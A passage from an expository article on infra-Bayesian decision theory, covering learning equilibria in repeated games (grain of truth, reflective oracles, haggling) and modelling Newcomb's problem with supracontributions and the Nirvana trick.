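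Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior can never finish learning that a stove always burns. It can never rule out every hypothesis on which touching the stove is beneficial, so it has to keep testing occasionally. Only a perfect model of the environment would end the need for these tests, and an agent with one would never have unexplained good luck.

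## Two learners in a repeated game: the grain-of-truth problem

An agent's hypotheses are especially likely to exclude the true environment when that environment contains another learner. Suppose Alice and Bob play the same game repeatedly, and each sees what the other did. Alice's environment consists of the game's rules and Bob's policy, so her hypotheses about it are hypotheses about Bob's policy. Bob's policy depends on what he believes about hers.

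The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains its own best responses. Each player has a prior that gives every policy in the class a positive probability, and chooses the policy with the lowest expected loss under that prior. If the chosen policy is in the class, the other player's prior contains a grain of truth. Otherwise, the setting may be non-realizable.

### How each player escapes the other's hypotheses

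In matching pennies, two players, Alice and Bob, each show one side of a coin. Alice loses 1 if the sides differ, and Bob loses 1 if they match. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which each is a best response to the others. The only Nash equilibrium of a single round is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability, which gives each an expected loss of ½.

Suppose each player assumes the other is tossing a coin with some fixed but unknown bias, and estimates the bias with Laplace's rule of succession. Each cares only about the current round, so Alice shows the side she thinks Bob is more likely to show, and Bob shows the side he thinks Alice is less likely to show. Each shows heads if both sides seem equally likely.

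| Round | Alice's probability that Bob shows heads | Alice shows | Bob's probability that Alice shows heads | Bob shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | heads | 1/2 | heads |
| 2 | 2/3 | heads | 2/3 | tails |
| 3 | 1/2 | heads | 3/4 | tails |
| 4 | 2/5 | tails | 4/5 | tails |
| 5 | 1/3 | tails | 2/3 | tails |
| 6 | 2/7 | tails | 4/7 | tails |
| 7 | 1/4 | tails | 1/2 | heads |
| 8 | 1/3 | tails | 4/9 | heads |

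Each player follows a deterministic rule that depends on the other's past moves, and neither has a hypothesis that describes such a rule. In round 4, for example, Bob gives heads a probability of 4/5, while Alice's rule makes her certain to show tails. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, point out that each player following such a rule shows heads about half the time in the long run. Neither player ever learns to predict the other's next move, but an observer who looked only at the averages would think that they had found the equilibrium.

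Alice could add Bob's actual rule to her hypotheses. She would soon identify it, calculate his next move and match it every time. But Bob has no hypothesis that describes this new policy. If he adds one, his best response changes and falls outside Alice's enlarged class. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, but two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other.

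Running each other's programs would not help, because Alice would have to simulate Bob simulating Alice, and so on without end. If each could somehow predict the other's next move with certainty, Alice would match Bob's move and Bob would avoid matching hers, which cannot both happen. This is the irreflexivity described in the previous section, except that the agent's model of itself is now inside its model of another agent.

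### What a grain of truth would achieve

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied infinitely repeated games in which the players know their own losses, see every action and have priors over one another's policies. They proved that if every prior contains a grain of truth, then for any ε > 0 there is almost surely a time after which the players behave nearly as they would in some ε-equilibrium. An ε-equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no player could lower their expected loss by more than ε by changing only their own policy.

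The proof relies on the merging of opinions, which makes each player's forecasts of future play accurate. Each player responds optimally to those forecasts, so the responses become nearly optimal against the other players' actual behaviour. The players do not need to know one another's losses or assume that the others are rational.

Some small classes of policies do contain their own best responses. Leike and colleagues give an example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which can have these losses:

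| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | Alice 0.3, Bob 0.3 | Alice 1, Bob 0 |
| Alice defects | Alice 0, Bob 1 | Alice 0.7, Bob 0.7 |

Defecting always makes a player 0.3 better off and the other 0.7 worse off. Let G_t be the policy that cooperates until round *t* or the other player's first defection, whichever comes first, then defects forever. The class contains G_t for every *t*, along with G_∞, which never defects first. After any defection, every policy in the class defects forever, so the best response is to do the same. Before that, the only decision is when to defect first. The best response to any prior over the class is therefore also in the class.

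A player who is sure of facing G_∞ can lose 0.3 in every round by cooperating, or can defect and lose nothing in that round but 0.7 in every later round. Cooperation is better if 0.3 < 0.7γ, that is, if the discount factor γ is above 3/7. Two players with priors over this class either cooperate forever or both defect from some round onwards, depending on their priors.

The class loses this property if it also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action. Suppose Alice thinks Bob will probably start defecting soon but may be playing tit-for-tat. If she is patient, her best response can be to defect before he does and then cooperate again in case he copies her, but no policy in the enlarged class does this.

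Even when the condition holds, the theorem depends on the game being infinitely repeated. Sandroni and Werlang showed in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that the condition does not ensure approximate equilibrium play in games with a long but finite horizon.

### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar proved in papers of 1997 and 2005 that in many repeated games, no class of policies can have four properties at once. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise them as follows:

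- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the others' actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the class remains the same under simple changes to its policies, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- **Purity:** for every random policy in the class there is a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the random policy gives more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best response within the class.

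Matching pennies shows how these properties conflict. Suppose Alice's best response to her beliefs is a deterministic policy A. By symmetry, the class also contains a policy for Bob that computes what A would show and shows the opposite. If Bob follows it, Alice loses every round. Learnability requires her to learn to predict his moves, and once she can, her best response is to match them. But A never matches them, so A is not a best response to her beliefs, which contradicts the assumption.

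Nachbar's theorem leaves open whether some less natural class of beliefs might succeed. Foster and Young ruled this out for a family of games without assuming anything about the players' beliefs. In their version of matching pennies, chance adds a small random amount to each loss once, before play begins, and each player sees only their own losses.

Suppose Bob loses 1 when both coins show heads but 0.98 when both show tails. He is willing to randomise only if his two choices have the same expected loss. If he cares only about the current round, this means he must believe that Alice will show heads with probability 0.98/1.98, or 49/99. His forecast depends on his initial beliefs and the moves so far, and there are only countably many finite sequences of moves. The chance that a randomly drawn loss makes him indifferent at one of those forecasts is zero, so Bob never randomises.

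The same is true of Alice. If both players also predicted well, each would be nearly certain of the other's next move and would play the best response to it. But in matching pennies one player wins if the moves match and the other wins if they differ, so the two moves can't both be best responses, and in every round at least one player makes a bad forecast.

Foster and Young extended this result to players who plan ahead. This case is much harder to prove because patient players might use predictable patterns of threats and rewards. Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which players use every action with positive probability in every equilibrium. If the random changes to the losses are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never comes close to equilibrium. This holds for any method of learning from observed actions,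 Bayesian or not.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues found a large class with a grain of truth by giving every player access to a reflective oracle, the imaginary device Kusum's forecaster also uses. A player can ask it whether the probability that a program outputs 1 on a given input is greater than *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. The oracle also determines the answers for programs that never finish.

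For example, a program could query the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong. A reflective oracle has to answer yes with probability ½, so the program outputs 1 with probability ½.

Players can find their best responses in a similar way. Let L_H and L_T be Alice's expected losses, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, if she shows heads or tails now and plays optimally afterwards. She considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

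½ (1 + L_T − L_H),

which is greater than ½ exactly when heads is the better choice. She asks the oracle whether the probability is greater than ½, and shows heads if the answer is yes. If heads and tails are equally good, the oracle may randomise, and either answer is fine. Her best response is therefore a program that consults the oracle.

The class consists of all policies that such programs can compute, including every ordinary computable policy. It also contains mixtures that cover the whole class, so a player can have a prior over all of it. The best response to such a prior is also in the class, which gives every player a grain of truth.

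Leike and colleagues thought that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would then apply immediately to repeated games with known rules. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three original researchers, found that the 2016 paper had not constructed the required class of policies or given a proof. They supplied both, showing that in any computable, infinitely repeated game, Bayesian players with these priors almost surely end up playing approximately as in an ε-equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probabilities.

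Their class avoids Nachbar's theorem because it lacks purity. It contains a random policy that, sooner or later, gives probability zero to the action chosen by any given deterministic policy in the class. Foster and Young's theorem does not apply either, because the class is countable and does not allow arbitrary real numbers to be added to the losses. The oracle can also shift the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in expected loss.

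Bayesian players may still fail if they don't know the game. Leike and colleagues describe two players with "dogmatic" priors playing matching pennies. Alice repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while Bob always shows heads. Alice loses a third of the rounds and Bob loses two thirds, and each could do better by changing policy. But each player's prior assigns a very high probability to any change bringing the maximum loss forever, so neither experiments.

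Thompson sampling solves this problem by making the players explore. A player draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by the hypotheses' current probabilities, follows the best policy for it for a while, and then draws again. If all players do this over the oracle class, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response approaches 1 in every computable game. The game need not consist of repeated rounds, and the players need not know at the start that other players exist. They may still respond badly in situations that never arise, because they have no chance to learn about them.

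These results rely on reflective oracles, which no program can compute. However, Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit computable, which means that a program can produce a sequence of answers that converges to the right one. Their procedure builds partial oracles, where the *k*th answers only the first *k* questions and gives its probabilities in multiples of 2^−*k*. It checks each partial oracle by running the programs that the questions are about for *k* steps, and backtracks if it finds no consistent extension. Each answer eventually settles, but the procedure never shows when this has happened.

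All players must also use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, because the rules leave some answers open. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical but hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Kosoy treats this approach as an example of a theory that divides agents into types and gives strong guarantees only when agents of the same type meet.

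*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and reflective oracles again provide a grain of truth. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Meulemans and colleagues proved that these agents approach a different kind of equilibrium, in which each policy is nearly a best response to beliefs that include these correlations between agents' choices. The agents can therefore cooperate in cases where a Nash equilibrium of a single round would rule it out, such as when an agent plays against a copy of itself.

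### A guarantee without a grain of truth

An infra-Bayesian does not need the other player's policy among its hypotheses. One of Alice's hypotheses can be a law that specifies the rules of the game and leaves Bob's actions open. This law is true whatever policy Bob follows and however complex his reasoning is, so if Alice learns it, her long-run average loss will be no greater than the lowest loss she can guarantee by knowing only the rules. Game theorists call that guaranteed loss her minimax loss, or her maximin payoff if they count rewards.

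In the prisoner's dilemma above, Alice's minimax loss is 0.7, because she could lose 1 if she cooperates but never more than 0.7 if she defects. In matching pennies, Murphy can foresee her deterministic policy and make her lose every round. But if the environment provides a coin that Bob cannot predict, and her law includes it, she can copy its tosses and have an expected loss of ½ whatever Bob does.

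This is already enough to give her a loss compatible with Nash equilibrium, because of the folk theorem. The theorem is that if the players are patient enough, almost any achievable combination of average losses in which each player does better than their minimax loss can arise in some equilibrium of the repeated game. In such an equilibrium, the players follow an agreed pattern of actions, and if one departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimax loss from then on.

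For example, Bob might cooperate in every round while Alice alternates between cooperating and defecting. Alice would lose 0.15 a round on average and Bob 0.65. If either departed from the pattern, the other would defect forever. Bob could save 0.3 once by defecting, but he would then lose 0.7 a round instead of 0.65, so he will keep cooperating if he is patient enough. It is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect.

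Kosoy therefore considers the infra-Bayesian result a disappointing solution to the problem of learning an equilibrium. An agent can achieve the result by learning the rules of the game and nothing about how the other player thinks. The result is also about losses rather than policies. Two players who cooperated unconditionally would each lose 0.3, which is an equilibrium loss, but their policies would not be in equilibrium because either could gain by defecting.

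The folk theorem also limits what Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees. Patient players who learn to predict one another perfectly may still settle into permanent defection or into Bob's bad bargain. The grain of truth does make their behaviour mutually predictable and nearly stable, and the infra-Bayesian guarantee covers neither property.

A known final round changes the set of equilibria, because both players defect in that round, which removes any reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Kosoy notes that tit-for-tat is still an approximate equilibrium if the game is long. With the losses above, the best departure from it is to defect in the last round, which saves 0.3 in total, or 0.0003 a round in a game of 1,000 rounds.

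### Infra-Bayesian haggling

Kosoy later proposed a learning algorithm that might do much better than the minimax loss. A scholar at MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers, developed Kosoy's draft into the post *Infra-Bayesian haggling*. The post argues that two players who use the algorithm will typically reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, where neither player could do better without the other doing worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, this rules out mutual defection but allows mutual cooperation.

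The algorithm starts with a finite set of hypotheses about the other players and a prior over them. It then repeats these steps:

1. Discard every hypothesis that experience has contradicted.
2. Of those that remain, keep the ones with the lowest guaranteed loss.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its prior weight.
4. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis until something contradicts it, and then return to step 1.

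The agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, since it always acts on the most favourable one it has not ruled out. It then plans for the worst case within that hypothesis. Learning theorists call algorithms with this kind of optimism upper-confidence-bound algorithms.

The hypotheses are partial laws with a finite number of states. For each state and action, a hypothesis lists the observations that may follow, without giving them probabilities, so a single observation that isn't on the list refutes it. An agent can suppose that the other player is using tit-for-tat, or that it cooperates nine times and then defects once, but not that it defects at random one time in ten, because that would require probabilities. Every agent also has a hypothesis on which anything may happen, which no observation can refute.

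The post proves one guarantee for a single agent. If a hypothesis in the set is true and has positive prior weight, the agent's average loss will, in the limit of a patient agent, be no greater than the loss that this hypothesis guarantees. The algorithm never discards the true hypothesis, so any other hypothesis it acts on guarantees a loss at least as low. Until experience refutes a false hypothesis, events stay within what it allows, so the agent's losses stay close to what it guarantees. Each switch to a new hypothesis adds a bounded amount of loss, and there are finitely many hypotheses.

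The proof assumes that the agent can always return to an earlier state under every one of its hypotheses, which rules out traps. An opponent who never forgives a defection would be a trap, because the agent could not test whether defecting is safe without permanently losing the chance to cooperate.

The argument about two players is informal. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player starts with the most favourable hypothesis, that it can defect while the other cooperates. Both defect, so both hypotheses fail. Each then tries hypotheses under which it can exploit the other most of the time, and these also fail. With each failure, the players accept a slightly higher loss, until some pattern of play can satisfy both. If their priors are similar, they may both end up accepting a loss of 0.3 and cooperating.

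They also have to start cooperating at the same time. The post handles this with "password" hypotheses, under which the other player will follow a particular pattern once the agent has played a certain sequence of actions, such as cooperate, defect, defect, and will continue as long as the agent does its part. If two players finish their passwords in the same round, both begin the pattern, and neither sees anything that refutes its hypothesis. There are about a million passwords of twenty moves, and the number of passwords grows much faster with their length than the number of ways the players' timing can differ. The players should therefore finish in the same round before they run out of passwords, provided that the lengths vary enough.

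If one player starts with somewhat fewer ambitious hypotheses, it gives way sooner and gets a worse outcome, such as Bob's loss of 0.65. If the difference is very large, that player may reach the hypothesis that anything can happen before it finds a pattern the other will accept. In the prisoner's dilemma it then defects forever, the other's best response is to defect too, and both lose 0.7. The post conjectures that two-player games end either close to a Pareto-efficient outcome or with one player following its minimax policy and the other responding optimally.

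The second ending need not be bad for either player. Suppose two friends prefer different pubs but would both rather be together than apart. If one insists on a particular pub, the other will follow, and both do better than if each had gone to their own. A prior that favours simple hypotheses also makes simple patterns of cooperation more likely, which might explain how players can settle on the same arrangement, out of several possible ones, without agreeing on it beforehand.

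Games with more than two players are harder because some players can form a coalition. In one of the post's examples, each of three players names a partner, and two who name each other share a prize. Once two players settle on each other, the third is shut out. In another example, two players stop bargaining once they have met their own demands, and the outcome isn't Pareto-efficient.

Agents that keep adding new hypotheses as they learn face another difficulty. Even after they begin to cooperate, they would occasionally deviate to test whether they could get a better deal, and this might refute the hypothesis on which the other player's cooperation depends. The post offers only the hope that they might eventually settle down again by the same process.

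Kosoy initially said that haggling showed that infra-Bayesian agents converge to Pareto-efficient outcomes, but added that there was no full proof yet. Kosoy thought the case without probabilities was "fairly straightforward" and the general case might be "quite hairy". The claim also depended on assumptions about the algorithm that nobody fully understood yet, and on milder assumptions about the prior.

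In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, Kosoy was more cautious and wrote that the argument was still informal, with "not even a rigorous conjecture at present". A Pareto-efficient outcome of haggling always exists in two-player games, but Kosoy did not know whether this holds with more players. It is also unclear whether good performance guarantees for a single agent would be enough to produce haggling, or whether a designer would have to choose an algorithm specifically to produce it.

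Even a complete proof would leave out much of how people deal with one another. Kosoy observed that haggling agents do not seem to learn a theory of mind, since they try one demand after another until something works. In a harder problem, agents would meet many different opponents once each, see each opponent's source code, and learn from experience what the code implies about behaviour. Kosoy believes a solution exists but has only vague ideas about what it would look like.

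## Newcomb's problem with an opaque box

In Newcomb's problem, the other party knows the agent's policy in advance and acts first, whereas in an ordinary repeated game the other player reacts to what the agent has already done. The problem is named after the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A perfect predictor called Omega has already put the million in box B if it foresaw one-boxing, or left the box empty if it foresaw two-boxing.

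A CDT agent takes both boxes because its choice cannot change what is already in box B, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever box B contains. An EDT agent takes only box B because an agent who does so can expect to find $1,000,000 there. An FDT agent also takes only box B, because Omega's prediction depends on the same mathematical function that produces the agent's choice. If that function outputs "one-box", Omega has predicted it. The EDT and FDT agents each receive $1,000,000, and the CDT agent receives $1,000.

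These theories can disagree even when the predictor is imperfect. If it is right with probability *p* whichever choice the agent makes, a one-boxer expects *p* × $1,000,000 and a two-boxer expects (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The one-boxer expects more when *p* exceeds 0.5005.

Philosophers still disagree about the right answer, as Isaacs and Levinstein point out in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. Kosoy and Appel use the FDT standard, under which an infra-Bayesian agent should one-box.

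### Why the agent cannot model Omega exactly

An exact hypothesis about Omega has to include what Omega put in box B, which depends on what the agent will do. Irreflexivity rules out such a hypothesis because, to work out the prediction, the agent would have to run its whole decision process as a single step within that same process.

The obstacle is computing time more than the length of the description. A program can contain a complete description of itself, as programs that print their own source code do. An agent could therefore store an exact description of Omega that includes a copy of the agent, but it could not run that description to the end before making its decision.

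Omega also doesn't fit the mathematical form of a standard hypothesis, because it responds to the agent's policy and not just to its actions. Aryal and colleagues treat this as a common failure of the standard assumptions, because markets, institutions and other AI systems also form expectations about an agent and respond to those expectations.

With an opaque box, however, the agent does not need a model of Omega. It sees the contents only after choosing, and the prediction always matches the choice. An ordinary environment in which one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000 therefore produces exactly the same observations as Omega does, and an agent can easily include it among its hypotheses. No such substitute exists if, before acting, the agent observes something that depends on the prediction. The opaque-box problem therefore needs little of the formalism that follows,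 but it is the simplest case for showing how that formalism works.

### Contributions and supracontributions

An infra-Bayesian agent can use a law that leaves Omega's prediction open, as Alice's law left Bob's actions open in the repeated game. For the agent to one-box, the law must also specify that Omega is never wrong. Otherwise, Murphy could choose any prediction and would leave box B empty whatever the agent did. One-boxing would then yield nothing in the worst case and two-boxing would yield $1,000, so the agent would take both boxes.

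Infra-Bayesianism expresses this with contributions. A contribution θ on a finite set of outcomes gives each outcome *x* a number θ(*x*) between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to at most 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the contribution is an ordinary probability distribution. If they add up to less, the missing mass is the probability of a logical contradiction, such as an agent doing what a perfect predictor foresaw it would not do. The expected loss under a contribution is

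E_θ[L] = Σ θ(*x*) L(*x*),

so missing mass adds nothing to it. Losses lie between 0 and 1, which means that a contradiction counts the same as the best possible outcome for the agent. Murphy wants the expected loss to be high and has no reason to choose a contradiction if a consistent alternative would cost the agent something.

A supracontribution is a set Θ of contributions that is closed and convex, like a credal set, and has two further properties:

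- It contains the zero contribution, which gives every outcome the number 0.
- It is downward closed. If it contains θ, it also contains every contribution that gives no outcome a higher number than θ does.

The expected loss under Θ is the highest expected loss under any of its members. Lowering a contribution never raises the expected loss, so the members required by downward closure, including the zero contribution, never affect a decision. Including them ensures that sets that would otherwise differ only in such members count as the same hypothesis.

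Suppose outcome *x* has a loss of 0.2 and outcome *y* has a loss of 1. Let Θ be the smallest supracontribution that contains the following two contributions. The first assigns 1 to *x* and 0 to *y*, so its expected loss is 0.2. The second assigns 0 to *x* and 0.1 to *y*, so its expected loss is 0.1. The worst-case expected loss over Θ is therefore 0.2. It would be 1 if Θ contained the distribution that makes *y* certain. Gelb describes a supracontribution as a fuzzy set of distributions, to which a distribution can belong to some degree. The distribution that makes *y* certain belongs to Θ to degree 0.1, because that is the largest fraction of it that Θ contains.

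A contribution is equivalent to a probability distribution with a weight attached, an object that Joe Halpern had already studied. Halpern and Leung proposed choosing the option with the lowest worst-case weighted regret. The infra-Bayesian rule applies the weights to expected losses instead. Kosoy prefers this because minimising worst-case regret does not work well with learning.

### The supra-POMDP

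A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state of its world. At each step the agent acts, the current state and the action determine a probability distribution over the next state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state.

A supra-POMDP has the same structure but uses supracontributions in place of distributions. It consists of:

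- a set of states S, a set of actions A and a set of observations O;
- an initial supracontribution Θ₀ over the states;
- a transition rule T, which takes a state *s* and an action *a* and returns a supracontribution T(*s*, *a*) over the next state;
- a map B from each state to the observation the agent receives in it.

Wherever a supracontribution has several members, Murphy picks one. A copolicy is Murphy's complete plan for these choices, which may depend on all earlier states and actions. A policy and a copolicy together determine a contribution over whole histories. Collecting these contributions for every copolicy, plus the others that the definition of a supracontribution requires, gives a law. The agent then applies the usual decision rule to this law.

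Gelb gives a general recipe for turning a Newcomb-like problem into a supra-POMDP. Each complete run of the problem is an episode. The hidden state records the policy that Omega predicted for the current episode and the observations the agent has received in it so far. The transitions work as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, Murphy chooses the predicted policy, with no restrictions.
2. If the agent's action agrees with the predicted policy, the prediction stays the same. The next observation has the probability that the problem specifies for an agent with that policy.
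3. If the action contradicts the predicted policy, T(*s*, *a*) contains only the zero contribution. All the mass disappears, and the history has no continuation.
4. At the end of the episode, Murphy chooses a new prediction for the next one.

This model does not describe how Omega makes its predictions, so the agent does not have to simulate Omega or itself. The agent only needs to know which policies are available in one episode and what happens if Omega predicts each one.

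The third rule compares the prediction only with actions that the agent takes. In Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, the agent makes one decision per episode, so a wrong prediction always leads to a contradiction. A wrong prediction does not always lead to a contradiction when the agent can see into box B before choosing, which causes difficulties discussed in a later section.

### One-boxing in the model

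The opaque-box problem has only two policies for an episode, one-boxing and two-boxing. Gelb assigns a loss of 0 to receiving $1,000,000 and a loss of 1 to receiving $1,000. The agent never receives $0 or $1,001,000, because either amount would require a wrong prediction. The table shows the expected loss for each combination of policy and prediction.

| Agent's policy | Murphy predicts one-boxing | Murphy predicts two-boxing | Worst case |
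|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | receives $1,000,000: loss 0 | contradiction, no mass: 0 | 0 |
| Two-box | contradiction, no mass: 0 | receives $1,000: loss 1 | 1 |

One-boxing has the lower worst-case loss, so the agent takes only box B. If the agent two-boxes, Murphy does best by predicting this correctly. If it one-boxes, Murphy is indifferent between the two predictions, but only because of how Gelb scales the losses. If losses instead measured the shortfall from $1,001,000, divided by a million, receiving $1,000,000 would have a loss of 0.001 and a contradiction would still have a loss of 0. Murphy would then prefer the correct prediction in both rows, and the agent would still one-box, since its worst-case loss would be 0.001, compared with 1 for two-boxing.

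The calculation depends on losses never being negative. If receiving $1,000,000 had a loss of −1 and receiving $1,000 had a loss of 0, a contradiction would be worse for a one-boxer than the correct prediction. Murphy would then choose the contradiction, both policies would have a worst-case loss of 0, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either. Subtracting 1 from every loss would not change the choices of an ordinary expected-loss maximiser or minimiser.

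The analysis is the same when the problem repeats. Murphy cannot gain from a contradiction in any episode, because it removes the mass of the entire history, including losses from earlier episodes. An agent that two-boxes in one episode out of ten has a worst-case average loss of 0.1, and its regret is also 0.1 because constant one-boxing loses nothing. If the supra-POMDP is among an agent's hypotheses and the agent's regret on it goes to zero, the proportion of episodes in which the agent two-boxes must go to zero too.

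As a law, this supra-POMDP is equivalent to the ordinary environment in which one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so an agent could not distinguish the two by observation. Kosoy still sees some value in the longer supra-POMDP description because it keeps logical and physical causation separate. The prediction is fixed before the agent acts, and the action never changes what is in the box. Kosoy suggests that this separation might make the problem easier to learn for an agent that has other evidence about the predictor.

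### The Nirvana trick

The 2020 posts use a different method, which Diffractor and Vanessa call the Nirvana trick, to make Murphy predict correctly. For each policy the agent might follow, they construct an environment with that policy hard-coded as Omega's prediction. If the agent departs from the hard-coded policy, it enters a state called Nirvana, where its reward is infinite (equivalently, its loss is minus infinity).

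The agent's hypothesis is the set of all these environments, and Murphy chooses among them after seeing the agent's policy. Newcomb's problem has two environments, one with a full box and one with an empty box. If the agent two-boxes, Murphy chooses the empty box, because the environment with a full box would send the agent to Nirvana. If the agent one-boxes, Murphy chooses the full box, because the environment with an empty box would send the agent to Nirvana. Each environment responds only to the agent's actions, and the outcome depends on the policy only because Murphy's choice does.

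An infinite reward can represent any problem in which outcomes depend on the agent's policy, but it complicates the mathematics. It also fails if the agent can randomise. A policy that tossed a coin before choosing would have some probability of departing from any deterministic prediction, so its expected reward would be infinite whichever environment Murphy chose. This is one reason the theory uses deterministic policies.

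Diffractor and Vanessa also considered a milder Nirvana, in which the agent receives the maximum ordinary reward in every later round. This version is more elegant and fits better with learning theory, but it covers fewer problems. Murphy may still choose a wrong prediction if the agent is very unlikely to expose it, or would do so only in the distant future.

For example, suppose that γ = 0.9999, the agent normally loses 0.5 a round, and a wrong prediction lets Murphy increase the current round's loss by 1. This adds 1 − γ = 0.0001 to the normalized total loss. If the agent has a probability of 0.01 of exposing the error and entering Nirvana, Murphy gives up about 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 in later losses, so it does better to predict correctly. If the probability is only 0.0001, Murphy gives up about 0.00005 and gains from predicting wrongly. As γ approaches 1, the gain from a single round shrinks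 towards zero, so any fixed positive probability of exposure eventually becomes enough to deter Murphy.

The trick works only with the worst-case rule. An agent that averaged over the environments would assign some probability to reaching Nirvana, so it would rate every policy as infinitely good. An agent that assumed the best case would need the opposite trick, in which a wrong prediction leads to an infinitely bad state. Kosoy confirmed that such an agent would also one-box. The reason to assume the worst is therefore that it provides a performance guarantee, and best-case reasoning provides no comparable one.

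Contributions make Nirvana unnecessary. The transition rule assigns no mass to anything that follows a contradiction, so it needs no special state or reward. In a later review of Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction, Appel wrote that the Nirvana trick had changed from a "weird hack that happens to work" into something that follows naturally from the most elegant form of the mathematics.

### Ordinary learners in the repeated problem

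Kosoy has pointed out that virtually any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm learns to one-box when this problem repeats. For example, a learner could record the average loss after each action and usually take the action with the lower average. It gets $1,000,000 whenever it takes one box and $1,000 whenever it takes both, so trying each action once gives it enough evidence to learn to one-box, even if it doesn't model the predictor.

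This may seem surprising, because such a learner appears to reason causally. In its model of the world, its action affects a hidden state, which in turn affects what it observes. Kosoy attributes the result to the fact that a learner has to infer causes from correlations. Its choice correlates perfectly with the contents of the box, so it treats a logical connection as a physical one. Kosoy suggested that reinforcement learning could be classified as a form of EDT, but it would then be unclear what kind of learner corresponds to CDT. A CDT learner would need some way to discover that its choices do not affect the box, although all of its experience suggests that they do.

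Experiments with standard algorithms are consistent with this. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) describes tests of unmodified algorithms on a version of Newcomb's problem in which a robot decides whether to make a repair. The algorithms learned the action with the highest expected utility.

Kosoy's observation depends on what Omega predicts, however. In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied agents that choose at random, with a predictor that knows the probabilities but not the result of each draw. In their version, the predictor fills the box with the same probability as the agent one-boxes. Their payoffs correspond to these losses:

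| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 1/3 | 1 |
| Two-box | 0 | 2/3 |

Let *p* be the probability that the agent one-boxes. The expected loss is 1 − 2*p*/3 in the rounds when it one-boxes and 2/3 − 2*p*/3 in the rounds when it two-boxes. Two-boxing therefore appears better by 1/3 whatever *p* is. But the expected loss over all rounds is 2/3 − *p*/3, which is lowest when the agent always one-boxes.

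Suppose a learner one-boxes 90 per cent of the time. It loses 0.4 on average when it one-boxes and about 0.07 when it two-boxes. Two-boxing appears better, so the learner does it more often, and the predictor then fills the box less often. By the time the learner always two-boxes, its average loss has risen from about 0.37 to 0.67.

Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate a value for each action and increasingly favour the action with the best estimate. They proved that if the estimates become accurate, even for actions the learner rarely takes, its policy can converge only to a "ratifiable" policy, in which every action the learner takes is optimal given that it has that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box. But a learner that stops exploring may settle on one-boxing, because it no longer finds out what two-boxing would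 yield.

Bell and colleagues note that the problem becomes an ordinary decision process if the predictor foresees the action itself and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. Kosoy's observation applies to this case. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, because a program can act pseudo-randomly while someone with its source code knows the probabilities.

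Learners that assign values to whole policies avoid the failure, because the average loss of 2/3 − *p*/3 favours one-boxing. The infra-Bayesian rule also compares whole policies. In a simulation by Aryal and colleagues, an infra-Bayesian agent that already knew the structure of the problem one-boxed when the predictor was accurate enough. But a learner can score policies without credal sets or contributions, so even the version with randomisation does not require infra-Bayesianism.

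### The objection that the answer is built in

One critic of the Nirvana trick argued that it contributes nothing to solving Newcomb's problem. The modeller decides which combinations of choice and prediction are impossible, gives them infinite reward, and then applies a rule that ignores them because of that reward. The critic said the modeller could have just crossed them out. The critic compared the trick to a shell game, because adding an option and immediately ignoring it gives the false impression that the theory has solved a difficult problem. The result would have been more informative, on this view, if the infinite reward had followed naturally from the theory.

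Replacing Nirvana with missing mass answers only part of this. It removes the artificial reward, but the modeller still specifies that a contradicted prediction has no continuation, which amounts to crossing it out. The problem's definition also specifies what happens to an agent with each policy. Given both inputs, the calculation for the opaque box could hardly have produced a different answer. An EDT agent would reach the same answer by giving probability zero to a wrong prediction.

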